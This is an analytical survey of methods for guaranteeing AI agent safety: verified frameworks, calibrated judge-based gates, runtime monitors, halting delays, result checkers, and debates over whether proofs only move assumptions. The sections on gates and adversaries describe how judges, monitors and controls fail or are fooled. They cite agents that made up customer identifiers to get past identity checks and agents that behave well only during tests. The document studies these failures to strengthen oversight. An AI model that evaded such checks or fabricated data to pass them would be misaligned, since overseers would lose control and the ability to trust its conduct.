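*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) assumes nothing about the language model, which may output any action. It verifies the framework, the ordinary software that turns the model's output into tool calls. The example is PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on a list and take only a limited number of steps.

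The proof compares two descriptions of the framework, one abstract and one detailed:

1. In the abstract description, every effect obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the language model produces.
2. Every step of the detailed description matches a step of the abstract one with the same action, and the match preserves obedience to the policy.
3. Every run of the detailed description therefore matches an abstract run, so all its effects obey the policy.

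Dafny checks the first two statements. The guarantee holds for any program inside the boundary, and a more capable language model does not weaken it. The same is true of Hamlen and colleagues' monitor for the boot sector.

However, the detailed description is a state machine, and Moon and Varshney state that the theorem holds relative to it, "not relative to the running Python". Dafny translates the verified code into Python, so users must trust the translation, the Python software and the code that turns the model's text into actions. The agent must also have no other way to affect the outside world. If a permitted tool can run any command on the computer, the theorem guarantees little more than that the agent used a permitted tool. The theorem does not cover properties that depend on the meaning of a text, such as truthfulness, so a permitted email tool could still send private information.

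The specification can also fail without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal statements from a template. In one experiment, the template did not fit the program, and a language model that could read the program's code left the relevant field empty. The safety statement then applied to nothing and was trivially true, but Dafny and three automatic checks for bad specifications all accepted it.

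Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. A program can check beforehand whether the plan respects the residents' rest hours, but it needs current information about the building to tell whether a room is closed for a medical procedure, and it can tell whether the robot is about to hit someone only while the robot is moving. If each of three checks fails with a probability of at most 1 per cent, all three succeed with a probability of at least 97 per cent, even if their failures are related. But someone has to measure those probabilities, which they list as an open problem because the steps in an agent's traces depend on one another.

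### Calibrating a fallible judge

None of these designs can prove that an email contains no private information. A gate can instead use a judge to score how likely an action is to break the rule, and block the action if the score reaches a threshold. Ray's theorem about which policies a gate can enforce assumes that the judge is always right. A second theorem in the same July 2026 paper allows for mistakes when the threshold is set by conformal prediction, using known violations as calibration data.

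Let H be the largest number of actions in a task and δ the risk limit for the whole task. If the gate misses a violation with a probability of at most δ/H at each step, then

P(at least one violation gets through) ≤ H × δ/H = δ.

The theorem assumes that past and future violations are exchangeable, and its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The guarantee also does not limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

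The formula n ≥ 1/α − 1 requires at least 19 known violations for a miss rate of 5 per cent on a single action. If the 5 per cent limit applies to a whole task of up to 20 actions, the limit for each action falls to 0.25 per cent, which requires 399 violations. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per task would require 19,999. Ray notes that calibrating on whole tasks instead of single actions removes the factor H (the maximum number of actions per task, here 20), but each task then counts as only one case.

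Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were violations. For a target miss rate of 5 per cent, all 23 thresholds blocked everything. Ray used half the data for calibration, which left at most 18 violations, one fewer than the minimum for that target, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

The results for a 10 per cent target, which needs only nine violations, are more informative about the judges. With the judge Gemma-2-9B, the gate missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of acceptable instructions. Given one random violation and one random acceptable instruction, the judges scored the violation higher between 66 and 86 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but still too unreliable for a gate that must rarely miss violations and rarely block acceptable instructions.

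The instructions in this test came without context, which often determines whether an action is acceptable. Ray therefore also made 123 pairs in which the action and the instruction were the same, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, but one with 7 billion did so 97 per cent of the time. Better judges could therefore make such gates much more useful. Ray also found that deliberate manipulation can make many judges miss more violations, and calibration on ordinary violations does not protect against this.

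### Do the formulas mean what people intended?

If a rule uses only concepts that a program can check, a formula can replace the judge, but someone must translate the rule into that formula correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this step the bottleneck. It reports that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions into a formal planning language.

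The lower figure matches a result by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They asked GPT-4o to translate descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks, and compared the output with correct versions. Of GPT-4o's translations,

- 96.1 per cent followed the grammar of the planning language,
- 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planning program could solve, and
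- 24.8 per cent described the right problem.

The 24.8 per cent is a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a safety rule, because the test used toy problems and GPT-4o is an old model that received no examples. The gap between 94.4 and 24.8 per cent matters more, because a formal tool can process a wrong translation without any sign of error. Zuo and colleagues found the errors only because they had correct versions to compare with, which someone formalising a new policy would not have. The corrections that He and colleagues made to their airline and retail formulas show that newer models still need human checking.

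### What blocking costs in completed tasks

The number of tasks an agent still completes matters as much as the number of violations. The table gives both for several of the systems.

| System | Harm without it | Harm with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household tasks | up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard | none | 59% of safe tasks | 54% of safe tasks |
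| ProbGuard, strictest threshold, halts the agent | 41% of runs unsafe | 3% | 59% | 10% |
| ProbGuard, same threshold, warns the agent | 41% of runs unsafe | 14% | 59% | 48% |
| Ray's stricter gate | 45 successful attacks in 949 runs | 4 in 949 | 25% | 18% |
| Soteria, airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% of runs with a violation | none | 64% | 88% |

Ray's stricter gate achieved its result by blocking 78 per cent of all tool calls. A more lenient gate with a different judge blocked 12 per cent and left task success almost unchanged at 24 per cent. It still allowed 30 successful attacks, and the reduction could be due to chance. Neither gate used a threshold from the calibration theorem, so these runs do not test the theorem.

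Ray also compared 389 matched pairs of runs with and without the stricter gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 pairs, and only with the gate in five. Ray concludes that a block changes what the agent does next. Two agents could behave identically until the first block, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recorded runs without a gate therefore cannot be used to predict how well a gate would work.

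Dantas and colleagues cite a more discouraging result from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). Blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The study tested two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, on airline and retail tasks. The same language model chose the actions and, with different instructions, checked them.

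The 94 per cent is the highest value observed, not an average. The paper describes it in one place as the share of rule-breaking actions that the verifier blocked, and in another as the share of runs in which it blocked such actions. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway so that the run could continue.

Many of the violations came from agents that made up a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. Agents rarely recovered after a block, going on to complete 21 per cent of tasks in the best setting and almost none in the worst. The checks also at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

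The figure of under 5 per cent does not hold for agents in general. In tests by He and colleagues on a later version of the airline tasks, agents with AgentSpec rules completed between 26 and 56 per cent without a violation. Adding their monitor to verified plans raised this share from 50 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 38 to 62 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking seems to reduce task completion less when the agent also learns what it can do instead. ProbGuard's results are consistent with this, since agents that received a warning completed far more tasks than agents the monitor halted, though the warned agents also caused more harm.

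Soteria's guidance made an airline task between 1.7 and 6.7 times as expensive. On a set of long computer tasks, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate from 30 to 19 per cent, although without safeguards the model completed only 12 per cent of the tasks with no violations.

### What can happen in 35 seconds?

A company can also stop an agent after something has gone wrong. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and give the order.

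The delay works like the three compulsory seconds of the tank's valve. If closing the valve took 35 seconds, up to 70 more litres could flow in, so someone would have to give the order before the level reached 30 litres. With an agent, someone must likewise give the order while another 35 seconds of activity would still be harmless.

That is often impossible, because agents work quickly. The coding agent that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 25.4 seconds per run, so it could finish a whole run during the delay. A single call can make a payment, email private information or delete the only copy of a file. Halting the agent after the first sign of trouble will usually be too late to prevent such harms.

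Halting is more useful against harms that build up. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, an agent could copy about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, which may be a company's entire customer database. Copying a terabyte of model weights would take more than two hours, so a prompt halt would prevent most of that theft. An agent that makes one unauthorised purchase a second would make 35 more before the halt, instead of thousands. Stopping the model's output does not by itself stop a program that the agent has already started, so someone may have to find and end that program.

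Earlier warnings would help, but ProbGuard's results suggest they are hard to get. In the driving simulations, the settings that produced no false alarms gave average warnings of at most 16 seconds, less than half of OpenAI's delay.

If a single tool call can cause harm, it has to be blocked before it runs. OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which removes many ways to cause harm outside the company, however long it takes to halt a run. An agent that books flights or answers email cannot work under that restriction. It needs a check that can block any irreversible tool call, and for rules about the content of a message, that check depends on a fallible judge.

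## Do these methods remove the hard assumptions or move them?

Every method described so far leaves something to be taken on trust. The table lists what that is for each method, and its last row adds result checkers, which are small programs that check the answers of other programs.

| Method | What the theorem establishes | What someone samples or observes | What the probability ranges over | Assumption that remains | Would its failure show in time? |
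|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a controller | every trace of the model is acceptable | nothing | no probability | the model includes everything that happens | not without a monitor |
| Monitor | the verdict is right for the events received | one run | no probability | the events are accurate and complete | no, a missing event leaves no sign |
| Gate | every executed trace obeys the rule | each attempted action | no probability | no action bypasses the gate, and the gate classifies actions correctly | no, a bypass leaves no sign at the gate |
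| Shield | no violation occurs in the model | the current state | no probability | the model includes everything that happens, and the sensors work | a burst pipe shows at once, a stuck sensor never |
| Shield with a risk limit | harm in the model stays within the limit | the state, and past transitions | runs, and the samples behind the estimates | the list of possible transitions is complete | rarely before the first surge |
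| Statistical model checking | the estimate is close, at a stated confidence | random runs | repeated samples of runs | the runs resemble operation | no |
| Conformal prediction | the region contains the truth at a chosen rate | past errors | the calibration data and the new case together | exchangeability | only after many misses |
| E-process | false alarms are rare | every step of a run | all runs in which the hypothesis is true | evidence builds up faster than harm | not if one miss is enough to cause harm |
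| Tested system with a proved monitor | the failure probability is at most a product plus the shared doubts | tests of the complex channel | demands, and programs the developers might have written | the assessor has judged the shared doubts correctly | no |
| Result checker | a wrong answer passes with a tiny probability | one answer | the checker's own coin tosses | the inputs are right, and the coin tosses are secret | no, wrong inputs pass |

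### One scale from testing to proof

One view is that the divide between proof and testing has dissolved into a matter of degree. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

- **0:** no quantitative guarantee
- **1 to 3:** tests, from improvised trials to random variations on a template
- **4 and 5:** fuzzing, first from outside the system and then with a view of its internal states
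- **6 and 7:** searches that would cover every input if they ran forever
- **8:** searches with a formula for how much a finite run has covered
- **9:** a sound bound on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a formal proof
- **10:** the same, with a proof short enough for people to read

They argue that strong guarantees need at least level 8. A statistical model checker's bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence does not quite fit level 9, because level 9 requires the bound to be true. The scale has no separate place for a confidence level.

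Dalrymple and colleagues also have a scale for the environment model, which they call the world model, and another for the specification. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in training data, through simulators learned from data (level 1) and models that experts have fully audited (level 3), to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and so needs no world model. The verifier's scale rises gradually from testing to proof, but a high score on it does not improve the world model or the specification, so a verifier can score 9 while its world model scores 1.

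### Checking one answer with coin tosses

Result checkers are the best evidence that the divide between proof and testing can disappear, because they need hardly any model of the world. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, proposed checking a program's answer to the input at hand. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, such a checker always accepts if the program is correct on every input, and rejects with very high probability if the program's answer to this input is wrong.

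The standard example is a test for matrix products that Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of the work of running a neural network. Suppose a program has multiplied two n × n matrices A and B and reports the result C. The checker draws a column r of n random zeros and ones and accepts if

A(Br) = Cr.

For a small case, take

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 2  0 |     reported C = | 4   4 |
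    | 3  4 |         | 1  2 |                  | 10  9 |
```

The last entry of C should be 8. If r is (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10) and the checker misses the error. If r is (0, 1), the left side is (4, 8) and the right side is (4, 9), so the checker rejects C. Two of the four possible columns reveal the error.

No error is harder to catch than this one. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Fix every entry of r except the one in position j. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the sum in row i of Dr, so at most one of the two choices makes the sum zero. A wrong C therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/2, and it passes with 20 independent columns with a probability of at most

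(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

For n = 1,000, multiplying the matrices by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while testing the result with 20 columns takes at most 60 million.

The bound holds for every A, B and C, whether the error comes from a bug, a hardware fault or a deliberate lie, so it needs no proof about the program that produced C. It also needs no calibration data and no assumption about which inputs are common, because the only randomness is in the checker's coin tosses.

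Random spot checks would be far weaker than Freivalds's test, which works because each random column mixes all the entries together. If one entry in a million is wrong, looking at 20 random entries finds it with a probability of 1 in 50,000. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example without such mixing, in which an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, it takes 299 random checks to find the conflict with 95 per cent probability, while checking all 100 in order is certain to find it.

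For this test, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) requires the answer to be final before the checker draws its columns. In the small example, if a program had access to r = (1, 0) before it answered, it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. The system must also use the same matrices that it checked, or a program could pass the test with one product and then use another.

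Even when these conditions hold, the test covers only the multiplication. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) points out that a checker cannot detect errors that were already in the input. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 50 litres, a checker will confirm correct arithmetic on that reading even when the tank holds a different amount.

The test also has practical limits. *Maverick* (2026), which uses it to check language-model computations that a user has outsourced, notes that when a matrix multiplies a single column, checking takes as much work as computing. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor needs access to the matrices, which is a problem if a company keeps its model's weights secret. And a company can pass every such test while its model writes a harmful email, because the test establishes only that the computer multiplied correctly.

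### Programs on paper and programs in machines

The opposite view is that these methods only move the assumptions. Fetzer (1988) made the best-known philosophical case for it in *Program verification*. He argued that deduction can establish what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that people can learn only from experience what a running program will do, because it is a cause in a physical machine. He concluded that a completely reliable proof of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

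Ten verification specialists replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that Fetzer's argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied just as angrily, distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from the inconclusive relative verification that does. Once both sides accept that distinction, they disagree mainly about who had claimed too much.

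Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, argued that the limits Fetzer described apply to all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. Barwise called confusing a model with what it models the "Fallacy of Identification". Models of computers fit unusually well, because people design computers to behave like the models. Models of a computer's users and surroundings fit much less well, and Barwise thought many so-called bugs are really mismatches between those models and reality.

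Barwise's article quoted a famous claim by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. A reader, the mathematician Richard Dudley, noticed that the quotation left out Hoare's qualification, "in any given environment". Shields, simulators and proofs about controllers all have to make the same assumption, that the environment is given.

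Result checkers narrow Fetzer's gap because they check the answer that the physical machine actually produced. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* (Mascagni, Ji and Li, 2017) uses a version of the test to catch faults in numerical computations. Unlike a checker that always makes the same comparisons, it has no class of faults that it will always miss. The checker also runs on a physical machine that can fail, but it is a short program and can be run on different hardware.

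### Does an environment model solve anything?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing whom Ladkin quotes, argued that every model must leave out detail, because that is what makes it a model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving an AI system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. The talk's main example is a proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove each sequence safe for humans, which would take a model of human biology far beyond current science.

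Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model only makes explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model good enough to prove a system safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means.

This reply is right that testing has hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show that the explicit ones are true. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubt about the model in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, with one step per second and an ε of 1 in a million, that gives about 92 per cent for one day. By the 3/p rule, supporting that ε at 95 per cent confidence would take 35 days of representative readings without a single departure from the model.

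They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. But a model that exists only inside a neural network is of little use to people who need to read and check it.

Another reply is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This works well for properties of the system's own behavior, such as never revealing a secret key, but less well for properties that depend on what happens outside the system. To prove that a program's messages never trigger a bug in someone else's server, engineers would need a model of that server, including the bug.

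The assumptions a guarantee needs depend on the property being guaranteed. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a fairly easy early goal. A machine that rejects sequences on a list has to compare sequences reliably, but it doesn't need a model of the human body. The difficult biology has moved into compiling the list. Experts can inspect and extend it, but it will not contain a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

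Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the most sweeping claim that the difficulty only moves. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe, or whether a program that rewrites itself will stay safe after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every attempt to avoid this limit runs into it again. For example, a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be general, and so needs its own supervisor.

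As with the boot-sector policy, this still allows a proof about one fixed, finite system, as Gumbau Mezquita accepts. The argument about supervisors also assumes that a supervisor must predict what the system will do. The boot-sector monitor works without predicting what the program inside it will do, and its guarantee still holds after that program has rewritten itself. Freivalds's checker is much weaker than the program it checks. But the monitor and the checker cover only narrow properties, and nobody has a comparable checker for "this agent will do no harm".

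### Will tomorrow resemble the sample?

Statistical methods need no model of pipes or people, but they must assume that new cases resemble old ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot justify this assumption, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Exchangeability is a precise version of the assumption for one set of data. The guarantee of conformal prediction follows from exchangeability, but the method gives no reason to believe that tomorrow's case is exchangeable with the earlier ones. An e-process can show that the data so far were not exchangeable, but no test of past data can show that the next case will fit.

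Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars. If a car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (By the arithmetic behind the 3/p rule, the confidence in that bound is about 63 per cent.) But if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the earlier miles no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

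Even if nothing changes, someone has to decide which past cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 days of records for the tank's ten-second predictions, with one prediction a day, and tomorrow will be a freezing public holiday:

| Past days | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,000 | 20 | 2 per cent |
| Freezing days | 40 | 12 | 30 per cent |
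| Freezing public holidays | 2 | 0 | 0 per cent |

All three rates are correct, but none is the single correct probability of a miss tomorrow. The widest class doesn't account for the frost, and the narrowest has too little data. The theorem that no useful method can guarantee coverage in every exact situation expresses the same difficulty mathematically. Engineers can calibrate separately for freezing days, but only because they already suspect that frost matters.

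In one situation the assumption is unnecessary. Suppose a company has stored 10,000 finished runs of an AI agent, and an auditor picks 299 of them at random. If at least 1 per cent of the stored runs contain a violation, the auditor has at least a 95 per cent chance of picking one that does. The runs need not be independent or resemble each other, because the probability comes from the auditor's own random choice, as in Freivalds's test. The conclusion covers only those 10,000 runs, and extending it to next month's runs requires the assumption again.

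### When moving an assumption is progress

That an assumption has only moved is not a decisive objection, since some assumptions are much better to have than others. A move is progress if the new assumption meets at least some of these criteria:

- It is weaker, so it holds in more circumstances.
- It is smaller, so there is less to get wrong.
- Someone can check it beforehand.
- If it fails, the failure shows in time to respond.

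The opening table covers the last criterion. This one applies the others:

| Method | What nobody has to assume any more | Is the new assumption weaker or smaller? | Can someone check it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a controller | that the tests included the dangerous case | smaller: a few ranges and a formula | partly, by measuring |
| Monitor | anything about how the system works inside | much smaller | yes, by testing the sensors and the reporting code |
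| Gate | that the program inside behaves well | smaller, if a program can check the rule | largely, unless a fallible judge applies the rule |
| Shield | that the learned controller is safe | smaller | partly, by measuring |
| Shield with a risk limit | that the learned controller takes few risks | smaller, but it needs a probability for every transition | only for common events |
| Statistical model checking | that a good result was not luck | no, ordinary testing needs the same one | partly, by comparing simulated with real runs |
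| Conformal prediction | that the predictor is accurate | weaker than independence | no, it concerns a future case |
| E-process | that the tested property will last | weaker | partly, by simulating how fast faults cause harm |
| Tested system with a proved monitor | that the two channels fail independently | smaller: one number for all shared doubts | no, it is a judgement |
| Result checker | that the program and its hardware are correct | much smaller | mostly |

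The result checker removes hard assumptions best. A gate that enforces a rule a program can check is also a clear gain, because engineers can verify a small framework but not a language model. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines, so people can rely on a proof written by an AI system without understanding either the system or the proof.

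The tank's shield also replaces a hard assumption with a better one, because it requires trust in four numbers about water flow instead of a neural network. But those numbers are easier to state than to confirm. The same kind of shield would be less helpful for a household robot, because the shield's model would have to include people, pets and hot liquids, and could easily be harder to check than the robot's behaviour.

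Statistical model checking barely moves the assumption, but it adds a measure of how likely the sample is to be misleading. Conformal prediction works even with a bad predictor, but its guarantee depends on cases that nobody has seen. An e-process can reveal some failures of that guarantee, provided they are frequent and a few do no harm.

In the two-channel argument, the single number for shared doubts is no easier to check than the assumption of independence, but it shows where further work would help.

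Experience in other fields suggests that moving an assumption can help if it becomes easier to test. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers who calculate loads still make assumptions about steel, but they can test them in a laboratory before anyone uses the bridge.

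Nearly every method still assumes that its specification matches what people intended and that its measurements reflect what is happening. Adding a shield to a monitor, or a conformal region to a shield, doesn't reduce the risk that they all rely on the same stuck sensor.

### Which guarantees survive an adversary who adapts?

The differences between these assumptions grow when there is an adversary, because an adversary can deliberately cause what would otherwise be a rare coincidence. The adversary might be a person who plants instructions in a web page, or the AI agent itself.

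Guarantees that hold for every action, such as those of a gate, a shield or a verified framework, withstand an adversary best. The adversary has to attack their assumptions, by finding a tool that bypasses the gate, feeding a sensor false readings or exploiting a gap in the rules. A shield with a risk budget has one more weak point, because the adversary may be able to change the probabilities in the environment.

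Guarantees based on past behaviour are the least robust. If an agent can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, no number of successful runs is evidence of how it will behave in use. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for all empirical evaluation and cite work on hidden model triggers that are cryptographically hard to detect. Conformal thresholds have a similar weakness.

With an e-process, the limit on false alarms survives but the ability to detect a fault may not. The bet described earlier multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8 after a miss and by 0.8 after a hit. An adversary who causes one miss in every six predictions changes the wealth by a factor of

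2.8 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.92

per cycle. The wealth shrinks, although the miss rate is 17 per cent and the hypothesis allows only 10. A gambler who staked less on each prediction would raise the alarm after roughly 140 predictions, but an adversary may need only one miss.

Freivalds's test keeps its full guarantee if the columns stay secret until the answer is final. Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to a person who questions a language model about a claim. The model may adapt its answers to everything the person has asked so far. If every check has a known maximum probability of letting a false claim pass, whatever came before, the person can limit the probability of ever accepting that false claim. The bound requires no calibration data, but anyone applying it has to supply the probabilities, including how often people make mistakes when carrying out a check.

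Adding checks also makes true claims more likely to fail. Suppose that in each round an honest model has a 99 per cent chance of answering adequately and the person has a 99 per cent chance of checking correctly, independently. The chance that a true claim passes all 20 rounds is then 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent.

This protection is available only where a suitable check exists. A program can check a matrix product, a sorted list or a formal proof far more easily than it can produce one. No such check exists for whether an email reveals private information, and asking a language-model judge again does not provide an independent check as drawing new random columns does. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a majority vote of N independent checks, each right at least two-thirds of the time, is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 249 checks are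 enough to bring the probability of error below one in a million. Lu warns that repeated calls to a language-model judge don't qualify, because their errors are correlated. An adversary's wording that reliably fools the judge will probably fool most of the 249 calls.
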